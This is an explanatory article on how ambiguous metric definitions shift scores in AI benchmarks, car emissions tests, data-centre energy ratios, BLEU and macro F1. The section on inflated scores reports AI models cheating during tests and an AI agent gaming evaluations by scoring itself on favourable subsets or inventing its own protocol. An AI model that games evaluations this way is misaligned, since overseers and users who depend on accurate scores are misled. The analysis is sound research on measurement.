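# Ambiguous metric definitions in AI benchmarks and safety evaluations

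## What a metric definition has to settle

An AI benchmark is a standardised test made up of a set of tasks, such as exam questions or faults in a computer program, and a rule that turns an AI model's answers into a score. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and regulators use them as evidence of what the model can do. The results can have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a US defence agency's speech-transcription benchmark in 1987 contributed to a years-long shortage of AI funding, and how a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, started the deep learning boom in 2012.

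Safety evaluations use much the same methods to measure how readily a model could cause harm. An evaluator might count how often the model refuses dangerous requests, or how often an attacker gets past its safeguards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of outcomes that pass or fail. Both kinds of test therefore tend to produce a percentage, and somebody has to decide what counts in its numerator and denominator.

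A metric definition is the full rule for turning a system's behaviour into a score. It specifies what to count, on which system, over which cases, and by what formula. Any step it leaves to whoever computes the number is an open choice, and two honest people can then report different scores for the same behaviour.

### Seven choices

- The concept. People often claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems, an example that NIST, the US standards agency, gives of a claim that doesn't match its test.
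- The cases. Somebody must decide which tasks belong to the test and how much each one weighs. The set of cases that the evaluator divides by is the denominator. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, takes two entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, with scores of 79.2% and 78.8%. The gap is two tasks. Giving equal weight to each software project that supplied the tasks, instead of to each task, asks a different question and could produce a different winner.
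- The system tested. A leaderboard row usually carries a model's name, but the thing tested also includes the scaffold (the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and runs it as an agent), the rule for when to stop, and a limit on time or money. Huang's point is that the score belongs to that whole configuration. Crediting it to the model alone takes extra evidence, such as tests of several models in several scaffolds.
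- The attempts. The attempt budget is how many tries the model gets at each task. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, Huang found that counting one success in four attempts as a pass added 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points over a single attempt.
- The judge. A person, a program or another model has to decide whether a response counts as a success, and this matters more than one might expect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten AI models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or not. More detailed instructions lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 points, and swapping one judge model for another shifted it by up to 56.1. The judges' own accuracy rarely changed much, so a check on accuracy alone could miss the shift.
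- The formula. Aggregation is the rule that combines single outcomes into one score. Averaging the attempts, taking a majority vote and accepting any one success each measure something different, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns evaluators. (The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)
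- Missing results. Some runs crash or time out. The evaluator can count them as failures, run them again or leave them out.

### One set of results, four scores

Suppose a model gets five attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves four tasks on all five attempts, three on two attempts, and three on none. That makes 20 + 6 + 0 = 26 successes in 50 attempts.

| Rule | Working | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 26 of 50 attempts | 52% |
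| One success is enough | 7 of 10 tasks | 70% |
| Every attempt must succeed | 4 of 10 tasks | 40% |
| Average over attempts, with two unsolved tasks dropped as "failed to run" | 26 of 40 attempts | 65% |

An evaluator can also combine these choices. Dropping the two tasks and accepting one success per task gives 7 out of 8, or 87.5%, which is more than double the strictest figure even though the graded answers are the same.

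None of these scores is the single correct one. A programmer who can easily check each answer and try again has good reason to care about the 70%, while the 40% is more relevant to somebody who plans to let the model work unattended. Whether the 65% is fair depends on why the two tasks were excluded. Excluding them seems reasonable if the test machine broke before the model had seen them, but it hides ten failed attempts if the model used up the time limit. A definition that only excludes tasks that "failed to run" leaves unclear which of these cases it covers.

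Even the plain 52% can answer two questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. These are different estimands, an estimand being the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. In the example both estimates come to 52%, but the uncertainty differs a lot. As a statement about these ten tasks, the figure has a standard error of about 4 points, since only the three tasks with mixed results add any noise. As a statement about all tasks of this kind, the standard error is about 14 points, because another draw of ten tasks might have been much easier or harder. (Attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack on a model's safeguards is judged to have worked, raises the same problem of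 what the number estimates.)

The difficulty in the ten-task example remains with 500 tasks. Huang compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified in all 45 pairs, requiring a lead of at least two points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only 5 pairs had a stable winner, and 39 were too close to call.

### Where definitions go wrong

The simplest fault in a metric definition is leaving something out. If a leaderboard requires a "success rate" but its rules don't specify how to treat repeated attempts or crashed runs, each entrant chooses a method, perhaps without noticing. Rules can also explicitly allow more than one method, for instance by accepting either an average or a best-of-five score. A tighter definition can remove both kinds of choice.

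A metric can also be defined exactly and still measure the wrong thing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, describes an image model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy because it had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Recomputing its accuracy would have given the same misleading number. Safety metrics have this problem too. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. Specifying the denominator more carefully would not fix this kind of fault, which requires a different test.

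Goodhart's law, in Strathern's wording, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This happens more easily when a metric's definition leaves choices open, because a developer who wants a better score can change the calculation instead of the model.

Two problems besides loose definitions also inflate scores. The first is contamination, or training on the test data. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 check in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, regularly solved easy problems that a coding-contest website had posted before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems posted later. It had probably memorised the older ones. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that it is still hard to establish how common deliberate training on benchmarks is, because companies don't disclose the training data of the leading closed models.

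The other problem is that a model may cheat during the test. NIST divides this into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, for example by looking up a walkthrough online, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. Both are problems with the model's behaviour, whereas an open choice in a metric definition concerns how an evaluator treats behaviour that has already been recorded.

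A metric definition has to settle how to count runs in which the model cheats. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, about 71 hours with them excluded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement, which seems right.

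Loose metric definitions can also encourage gaming. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a pilot study in which an AI agent received published scientific papers with their code and data and tried to improve the reported metric. The agent severely gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, sometimes by scoring itself on a favourable part of the test set and sometimes by inventing its own protocol. The paper adds that such failures can happen without malicious intent, and that official code repositories often lack a clear metric definition.

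### How many benchmarks define what they measure

The largest review of this question, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025), covers the concept, which is the first of the seven choices, and how benchmarks selected their tasks and scored the answers. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. For each article, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims.

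Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The reviewers classed 52.2% of those definitions as widely agreed and 47.8% as contested (for example, "harmlessness"). That means about 22% of the benchmarks had no definition, 37% had a contested one, and 41% had a widely agreed one. For scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with a reference answer, and 17.1% at least partly on a language model as judge. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

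The denominator of the 47.8% figure is itself ambiguous. The results section gives it as a share of the definitions, while the recommendations give it as a share of the benchmarks. On the first reading, which is more explicit, 59% of benchmarks had a contested definition or none. On the second, the total could be from 48% to 70%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Later summaries vary accordingly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives "more than half", while the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives "around half" and describes these benchmarks as lacking a clear definition, which is a stronger criticism than having a contested one.

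The review also has limitations. When second reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, agreement was only moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and experts can disagree about whether a definition counts as "contested". The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. Even so, the results are poor enough that only a very large error would change the overall conclusion.

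Even when a metric is clearly defined, people who run the benchmark may not report the settings they used. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 reported results into one database and checked whether each included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of these settings and the outsiders' included 16.6% on average. Some of the gap may come from how the database collected its entries, but anyone comparing public scores is missing the same information. In January 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

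### Four grades of conduct

Readers can't tell from a favorable score alone how the evaluator arrived at it. If an evaluator publishes 65% for the model in the example, they could have reached that figure in at least four ways.

It may be unnoticed variation. The test software skipped the two tasks after a crash and divided by what was left, and nobody looked. The code and the run logs would show this, and one would expect such slips to hurt some models as often as they help others. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. That is the sort of disagreement to expect from people filling gaps independently. (The threshold takes no account of chance, so part of it will be noise.)

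The evaluator may have disclosed the choice by reporting 65% on the eight tasks that ran and stating that two did not. The evidence for this is the report itself, preferably with results for each task, so that a reader can calculate the 52% that results from counting the two missing tasks as zero. A preregistration, which is a plan fixed before the evaluator collects any results, is stronger evidence than a footnote written afterwards.

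Selective calculation means choosing among permitted calculations based on their results. Here the evaluator calculated both 52% and 65% and published 65% because it was higher. An evaluator who discloses the rule may still have chosen it after seeing both results. Proving selective calculation requires internal records, such as drafts, messages or logs of discarded runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

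Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do are supposed to try many prompts and settings, so a long list of discarded settings is not in itself evidence of selective calculation. The network's safeguard is to try settings on one set of tasks and report the score from another. For outsiders, the best available sign of selective calculation is a run of choices that all favour the same party, though this justifies suspicion more than a firm conclusion.

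It is easier to prove that an evaluator broke a rule than to prove what the evaluator intended, but only if the benchmark has a rule for the case. If its terms count a missing task as a failure, a score of 65% that excludes missing tasks is wrong, and the terms and logs are enough to show it. If the terms don't cover missing tasks, a critic can show at most that another permitted calculation would have given 52%.

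## Disputed calculations in technical standards: car emissions and data-centre energy

Car regulators were arguing about metric definitions long before AI developers were. Those arguments are better documented, because an agency can retest the same model of car on a track and can make a company hand over its data. Three of the four cases here concern cars, and the fourth concerns data-centre electricity use. In all four, there was a published rule that still allowed very different numbers.

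### Hyundai, Kia and the coastdown test

US testers measure a car's fuel consumption and emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as air, tyres and drivetrain would on the road. Engineers first have to measure this resistance, called the road load, outdoors. If their figure is too low, the rollers resist too little and the car burns less fuel in the laboratory than it would on the road.

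Engineers usually measure road load with a coastdown test. A driver takes the car to high speed on a flat track, puts it in neutral and lets it roll while instruments record how quickly it slows. Force is mass times deceleration, so a 1,500 kg car that takes 8 seconds to slow from 105 to 95 km/h faces about 520 newtons of resistance. Engineers repeat the calculation for each band of speeds and fit the curve F = A + Bv + Cv² to the results, where v is the speed. They then program the dynamometer with A, B and C.

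In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran its own coastdown tests on production cars from many makers. Several Hyundai and Kia models had more road load than the companies had reported, in some cases substantially more. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) lists four features of the companies' procedure that, added together, seem to have produced the low figures:

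- They tested only in a range of temperatures at which their cars coasted farther and faster.
- They prepared the tyres for the best results.
- They ran a large number of tests and chose favourable results instead of the average.
- In certain cases they relied mostly on runs with a tailwind.

Some invented numbers show how much the last two could matter. Suppose a set of runs averages 8.0 seconds in the speed band above, while the best three average 8.4. Using only the best three gives about 496 newtons, nearly 5% less than using the full set. Wind matters because air resistance rises roughly with the square of the speed at which the air meets the car. At 100 km/h, air resistance is 0.9² = 81% of its still-air value with a 10 km/h tailwind and 1.1² = 121% with the same headwind. The average is 101%, so the wind almost cancels out. With three tailwind runs for every headwind run, the average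 is 91%.

Hyundai and Kia settled the case in November 2014, agreeing to pay a civil penalty of $100 million, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, over about 1.2 million vehicles. They also gave up 4.75 million emission credits, which carmakers can trade. Each credit represents one tonne of greenhouse gases saved beyond what the standard requires. The EPA valued the forfeited credits at over $200 million, so the credits the companies had claimed using the metric were worth more than twice the fine.

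Hyundai replied, in a statement Autoblog printed in full, that government regulations and guidance "afford broad latitude to vehicle manufacturers in determining test conditions". Apart from one data-processing error, it blamed the restatement of its ratings on how it had interpreted the rules within that latitude. The two sides also gave different figures for the size of the problem, though both may well be true. Hyundai gave 1 to 2 miles per gallon for its own cars in combined city and highway driving, while the government gave 1 to 6 across both companies, depending on the vehicle.

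The "latitude" defence seems stronger for temperature and tyres than for the choice of runs. Sung Hwan Cho, who headed the companies' US technical centres, said that hundreds of parameters affect road load and that some points of the procedure need interpretation, according to Mays's *Hyundai, Kia Mileage Mishap* (2012). His example was breaking in tyres on a test track instead of on simulated public roads. It is harder to see how a need for interpretation would justify choosing the best results over the average. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview of road-load determination procedures* (2015) gives averaging runs in opposite directions as an example of "good engineering judgment", and a copy of the current rule at CustomsMobile specifies that road load describes the car at 20 °C with no wind. Both texts are later than the disputed tests, though, and "good engineering judgment" itself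 leaves room for choice.

No court settled the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree* (2014) records the government's allegation that the test protocols did not conform to the specified procedures, and the companies' denial of any violation or liability. The public record does not establish whether the companies intended to mislead. An official of the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose coastdown standards the US rules use, told Mays that the companies "never tried to mislead people". But all four choices that the EPA listed made the cars look better, which gives grounds to suspect selective calculation.

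Besides the fine, the decree required the companies to form a certification group whose members had no role in developing vehicles, and to give the EPA the raw data behind their road-load figures for the 2015 and 2016 model years. They also had to audit production cars using staff who did not know the results in the original applications, which makes it hard for auditors to choose test runs that match those results.

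In February 2015, the EPA issued new guidance for the rest of the industry, to apply from the 2017 model year. Autoblog (2015) reported that it covered the mileage and tyre age required of test cars, and how the EPA audits road load. *EPA Unveils New Guidelines On Automaker MPG Label Tests* reported that carmakers also had to measure road load at all speeds up to 70 mph, rather than at 50 mph as before. Kessler (2015), in *E.P.A. Issues Stiffer Rules on Vehicle Fuel Ratings*, noted that nobody had updated the test rules for over ten years. The EPA had originally promised formal regulations, but Green Car Reports described what it issued as non-binding guidelines, so compliance depended largely on the threat of an audit.

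In February 2026, the EPA removed the part of this system that required manufacturers to measure and report greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles and to meet its standards for them (EPA memorandum, 2026).

### When a high reading pays

Hyundai and Kia gained from low readings, but a few years later the way the EU set its targets gave European carmakers a reason to want high ones.

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sells. Until 2020 it judged compliance by the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test from the 1970s, and the limit for that year was 95 g/km. By 2017, real emissions were almost 40% above the official figures. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a report from the European Commission's research centre, attributes this gap to loose test conditions, including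 road loads measured in optimised conditions and test weights lower than in real use. The EPA had alleged something similar in America.

A longer and more demanding test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), began to replace the NEDC in 2017. Nobody yet knew what the whole fleet would emit under the new test, so the Commission proposed the next targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 WLTP baseline, 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030. During the changeover, each car therefore had two official values. The NEDC value was used to check whether the maker met its current limit, and the WLTP value was used in calculating the baseline for future limits. A maker would therefore benefit from a low NEDC value and a high WLTP value.

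In July 2018 the Commission reported signs of both. The commissioners for industry and climate set out the evidence in a letter and an informal paper. Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, made both documents public in *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*. The paper described two separate effects, and the group's *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018) quotes the description at length.

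One effect came from how manufacturers set up the car. Some WLTP tests began with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it. Some ran without the start-stop system, which switches the engine off when the car is stationary, and in some the car changed gear at higher engine speeds. The Commission estimated that these practices added about 5%. The other effect came after the test, when manufacturers could declare a higher value than they had measured. Declared values were 4.5% above measured ones on average, and up to 13% above for individual approvals.

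Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives an example that combines inflated measurements with inflated declarations. A car that should measure 100 g/km measures 105 because of the test set-up, and the maker declares about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives 93.5, which is only 6.5% below the true starting point of 100. More than half of the intended reduction is lost, although the target is still nominally a 15% cut. The percentages come from the Commission, but the example is the campaign group's own and assumes that the whole fleet behaves like this one car.

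Manufacturers denied inflating emissions. *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) quotes the German carmakers' association as saying that reporting higher emissions "would be counterproductive". Volkswagen said that independent institutions supervised the tests and ruled out any artificial increase for its brands. PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, said there was "no cheating".

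The association had a point, since higher official emissions mean higher taxes on the car. Transport & Environment drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the companies must have colluded because none would accept that handicap alone. This inference from incentives needs more support than the test results provide. Carmakers also have an innocent reason to declare a high value. Suarez and colleagues explain that they leave a margin because regulators check cars from the production line against the declared figure. But a safety margin doesn't explain a flat battery or a disabled start-stop system, which are more suspicious.

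Car makers had understated emissions for years, so the WLTP rules prohibited them from declaring less than the measured value. If a maker had run only one test, the declared value had to be at least 1% higher than the measured one. The rules set no upper limit, so makers could overstate emissions.

The European Commission closed most of the gap in December 2018. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* (2018), which covers vans and has a parallel text for cars, required any technology that affects CO2 and is meant to work during the test to be running in both the NEDC and WLTP tests. Automatic cars had to use the same driving mode in both. Testers had to correct every WLTP result for changes in battery charge, and manufacturers had to report measured as well as declared values for vehicles registered in 2020. EU law then based the 2025 and 2030 targets on the measured values. Switching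 to measured values would not have been enough without the test rules, because a car could still have been set up to perform badly in the test.

The 2020 data give a rough estimate of the change's effect. Suarez and colleagues found that declared values for non-electric cars were on average 4.8% above measured ones. With measured values, the baseline is 110.1 g/km and the 2025 target is 93.6 g/km. (The inflated 110 in the campaign group's example is unrelated.) Adding 4.8% would have raised the baseline to about 115 g/km and the target to about 98 g/km.

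Hyundai's and Kia's European brands had some of the smallest margins, below 2%, while Seat, Ford's German company and a few others averaged over 6%. It seems a manufacturer could manage with a margin well below 4.8%, though companies may differ in how much they worry about failing a check.

The fix left out the targets for 2021 to 2024, which still used declared values. A maker that inflated its 2020 declarations could therefore gain for four years, but only if it then narrowed the gap between its declared and measured values, since the EU also judged compliance by declared values. Because the gain depends on a change between years, the inflation is hard to identify from a single year's figures. *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*, by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, recommended in 2020 that public databases show measured and declared values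 separately.

### An assumption about how people drive

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs out. Its emissions depend heavily on how often the owner plugs it in, which no laboratory can observe. The official figure relies on a utility factor (UF), the share of driving that the rules assume takes place in the battery-depleting mode:

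Official CO2 = UF × (CO2 while using the battery) + (1 − UF) × (CO2 once the battery is flat)

A car that emits 160 g/km on petrol and nothing on electricity has an official figure of 0.15 × 160 = 24 g/km with a utility factor of 0.85, and 0.50 × 160 = 80 g/km with a factor of 0.50. The official emissions more than triple, although the car and both laboratory measurements are the same.

The manufacturer doesn't choose the factor. It comes from a curve in the EU regulation, which rises with the distance d that the car covers in the test before its battery runs down:

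UF = 1 − exp(−[c₁(d/D) + c₂(d/D)² + … + c₁₀(d/D)¹⁰])

The ten coefficients c are fixed, and D is a scaling distance that was originally 800 km. A larger D means a lower factor for the same car. In 2023 the Commission adopted two increases in D, to 2,200 km for newly approved models from 2025 and to 4,260 km from 2027, with all other new cars following a year after each step. For the 160 g/km car, with a d of 70 km, the steps work out like this:

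| Rule | D | Utility factor | Official CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 km | 0.84 | 26 g/km |
| From 2025 | 2,200 km | 0.54 | 73 g/km |
| From 2027 | 4,260 km | 0.34 | 105 g/km |

The corrections were made because the EU now has measurements of the fuel that cars actually burn. New cars carry meters that record it, and manufacturers have to pass on the data. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 g/km of CO2, about six times the official figure of 24 g/km.

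Not all of the gap comes from the utility factor. If the example car emitted 160 g/km whenever it ran on petrol, it would have to do 91% of its driving that way to reach 145. But ordinary petrol and diesel cars use about 20% more fuel on the road than in the test. If the example car did too, it would emit 192 g/km on petrol and reach 145 with about a quarter of its driving on electricity. That is still far below 85%. In many plug-in hybrids, the engine also starts in electric mode when the driver accelerates hard or the car is cold. The average also combines owners who charge every night with others who hardly ever do.

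Carmakers have objected mainly to the 2027 step. They argue that it penalises plug-in hybrids for their drivers' habits, and that past data understate how much people will drive newer models on electricity, because these have longer electric ranges and faster charging. They also say that plug-in hybrids are a useful transition for buyers who aren't ready for a fully electric car. Supporters of the corrections reply that there is little reason to keep an assumption once measurements are available. If drivers of newer cars do charge more, the meters will record it and the EU can raise the factor again.

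The supporters seem to have the stronger case on measurement. The carmakers' concern about the transition is a reason to discuss the target, but it hardly justifies keeping an official number that is wrong by a factor of six. Even the 2027 factor looks fairly generous, since it gives the example car 105 g/km when the real average was 145 g/km.

The factor will matter more if the EU softens its target for 2035. Existing law requires a 100% cut in the average emissions of new cars by then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed 90% instead. It argues, in a document on the Council of the EU's website, that too little flexibility risks leaving manufacturers unable to comply. Slides from the Council show national governments examining the proposal in 2026. Those governments and the European Parliament must both approve a text before it becomes law.

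Under a 100% cut, the utility factor could hardly rescue plug-in hybrids, because any petrol driving at all puts the figure above zero. Under a 90% cut the fleet limit would be about 11 g/km, a tenth of the 110.1 baseline. If the rest of a maker's cars were fully electric, plug-in hybrids like the one above could make up over 40% of its sales with the original factor, 15% with the 2025 factor and about 10% with the 2027 factor. A parameter in a technical annex would decide how many cars with engines Europe sells. (This ignores adjustments for vehicle weight and the conditions attached to the remaining 10%, which, according to the ICCT (2025), makers would have to offset with renewable fuels and green steel.)

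The proposal would also count a battery electric car as 1.3 cars in its maker's average until 2034, if the car is made in the EU and is no longer than 4.2 metres. A company that sells one such car and one petrol car at 100 g/km has a true average of 50, but its official average would be 100 ÷ 2.3, or 43.5. This adjustment is at least explicit. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2026) estimates that the whole package would add 720 million tonnes of CO2 between 2025 and 2050, about 10% more than under current rules, but this projection depends on how the group expects manufacturers to respond.

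### Power usage effectiveness

Data centres, including those that train and run AI models, use electricity for cooling, lighting and power conversion as well as for computing. The standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

A value of 1.0 would mean that every unit of electricity reached the servers, storage and network equipment, so lower values are better. Small differences can have legal consequences. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, for example, set a ceiling of 1.2 for data centres opening from July 2026.

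The ratio depends on where one draws the line between the building and the IT equipment. Suppose a data centre takes in 1,300 MWh in a year. Of this, 1,000 MWh leaves the backup power units for the servers and 960 MWh arrives, with the other 40 MWh lost as heat in cables and transformers. Inside the servers, the fans that cool the chips use 60 MWh and the electronics use 900 MWh.

| What counts as IT energy | Working | PUE |
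|---|---|---|
| Output of the backup power units | 1,300 ÷ 1,000 | 1.30 |
| Input to the servers | 1,300 ÷ 960 | 1.35 |
| Input to the servers, minus their fans | 1,300 ÷ 900 | 1.44 |

The international standard for power usage effectiveness (PUE), ISO/IEC 30134-2, dates from 2016 and was revised in 2026. The 2016 text allowed operators to meter IT energy at the backup power units, at the distribution units, or at the equipment itself, and defined a category for each. It also called for a full year of data, which prevents an operator from reporting only a cold week in January. Two operators who follow the standard can still get PUEs of 1.30 and 1.35 for identical buildings, and if a press release leaves out the category, readers can't tell why the figures differ.

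Server fans create a problem that no choice of meter solves. They do the same job as the building's cooling system, but their electricity counts as IT energy because they sit inside the servers. If the operator lets the rooms get warmer, the cooling plant might use 20 MWh less while the server fans speed up and use 30 MWh more. Total consumption would then rise from 1,300 to 1,310 MWh, and IT energy from 960 to 990 MWh. PUE measured at the servers would improve from 1.35 to 1.32, even though the data centre would use more electricity for the same work.

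PUE can also worsen when a data centre saves energy. If the operator replaces the fans with liquid cooling whose pumps use 20 MWh and count as part of the building, total consumption falls by 40 MWh to 1,260 MWh, but IT energy falls to 900 MWh and PUE rises to 1.40. An operator who wants to meet a PUE limit therefore has a reason to reject the design that uses less energy.

PUE also does not measure whether the computing is useful. An idle server's power counts towards the denominator, so switching the server off can make PUE worse. The metric is reasonable for an engineer tracking one building's cooling over time with the same meters, but it is much weaker for ranking companies or measuring how much energy an AI model needs.

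### Four patterns

These cases show four ways a number can mean something other than what readers think it means, and fixing one may do little to fix another.

| Pattern | Case | Who controls the choice | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable averaging | Coastdown runs | The company testing | A fixed rule for which runs count, and repeat tests by outsiders |
| Baseline inflation | WLTP values for 2020 | The company whose future target depends on the result | Identical set-up in both tests, and measured values |
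| An assumed parameter | Utility factor | The regulator | Replacing the assumption with data from use |
| A movable boundary | PUE | The operator, within the standard | Naming the metering point and publishing both energy totals |

An outside test works well against favourable averaging because the auditor's result differs from the company's. It would not expose a bad utility factor, since the auditor would apply the same factor and get the same 24 g/km. An auditor who only looks for flattering results can also miss baseline inflation, as the lack of an upper limit on declared values shows. An AI developer can exaggerate its progress in the same way by testing its old model with a worse set-up than its new one, and the old model's low score will not look suspicious to such an auditor.

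AI evaluations can also depend on assumed parameters and movable boundaries. An evaluator may assume that users will make a certain number of attempts, or credit a model with work that its scaffold did. The arithmetic can be correct in both cases, so it is useful to ask for the component figures, such as a plug-in hybrid's separate emissions on petrol and on battery, or the two energy totals behind a PUE. With these, a reader can apply a different factor or boundary without repeating the test.

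## One metric name, several formulas

Several widely used metrics have more than one formula in use under the same name. Researchers can save a language model's outputs once and score the same file with each formula, so any difference in the scores must come from the formulas.

### BLEU

BLEU has been the dominant automatic metric for machine translation since 2002. It compares a system's translation with one or more human translations, the references, by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the system's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score combines the four:

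BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the reference.

Before the code can count anything, it has to split the text into tokens, which means deciding what a word is. If a system writes "the well-known writer left" and the reference has "the well-known author left", the treatment of the hyphen changes the counts:

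| Tokenization | Matching single words | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "well-known" is one token | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| "well" and "known" are two tokens | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) measured how much BLEU scores change with tokenization. Post took one system's translations in 12 language directions from a 2017 translation competition and scored them with a popular tokenizer, with the same tokenizer plus compound splitting, and with the competition's own script. The highest and lowest scores differed by about 1 point on average. The largest gap was 1.8 points, for German to English (31.2 against 33.0), which is more than the improvement many papers report. Ignoring capitalization as well would have raised the 33.0 to 34.2.

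Besides tokenization, researchers choose how many reference translations to score against and which version of a test set to use. On an English–Finnish test, one system scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. A popular English–German test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers don't state which one they used.

Most of this looks like unnoticed variation. The competition's script gave a higher score than the popular tokenizer in nine of the 12 directions and a lower one in three, so a researcher who stuck to either would sometimes lose by it. Post also admits that an early version of his own code had processed the references by mistake and shifted his scores by half a point. But he could not determine the exact configuration behind four of seven influential papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind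 today's language models. If nobody knows which calculation a paper used, nobody can rule out that its authors tried several. (Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that does the tokenization itself and prints a record of its settings.)

Other text metrics have the same problem. *CiteBench* (2022) reports that ROUGE, a similar word-overlap score, rose by about 3 points after a switch from one software package to another. Only one of the packages reduced words to their stems by default, so that "walked" would match "walking".

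### Macro F1

BLEU's formula is at least fixed once somebody has settled the tokens and references. For macro F1, researchers use two different formulas.

Macro F1 scores classifiers, which sort items into classes. For each class, precision (P) is the share of items labeled as that class that belong to it, and recall (R) is the share of items in the class that received the label. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 combines results across classes, giving a rare class as much weight as a common one.

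Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers do this last step in two ways:

- Averaged F1: calculate F1 for each class, then take the mean.
- F1 of averages: take the mean precision and the mean recall over all classes, then calculate a single F1 from those.

Consider a data set with 100 items of class A and 10 of class B. A classifier labels 10 items A, all correctly, and labels the other 100 B.

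| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Class B | 10/100 = 0.10 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Mean of the classes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

Averaged F1 is 0.18, while F1 of averages is 2 × 0.55 × 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.55) = 0.55. The classifier got 90 of 110 items wrong, so 0.18 seems the fairer description. F1 of averages is higher because perfect precision in class A offsets very low precision in class B, and perfect recall in class B offsets very low recall in class A.

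The choice of formula can also change which classifier scores higher. Tossing a coin for each item would, on average, label half of each class correctly, which gives an averaged F1 of 0.40 and an F1 of averages of 0.50. The coin therefore scores much higher than the classifier on averaged F1 but lower on F1 of averages.

Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is never lower than the average of per-class F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5, though only when a classifier's errors are very lopsided. In their simulations with milder imbalances, the difference was at most about 2 percentage points, which can still change the ranking of closely matched classifiers.

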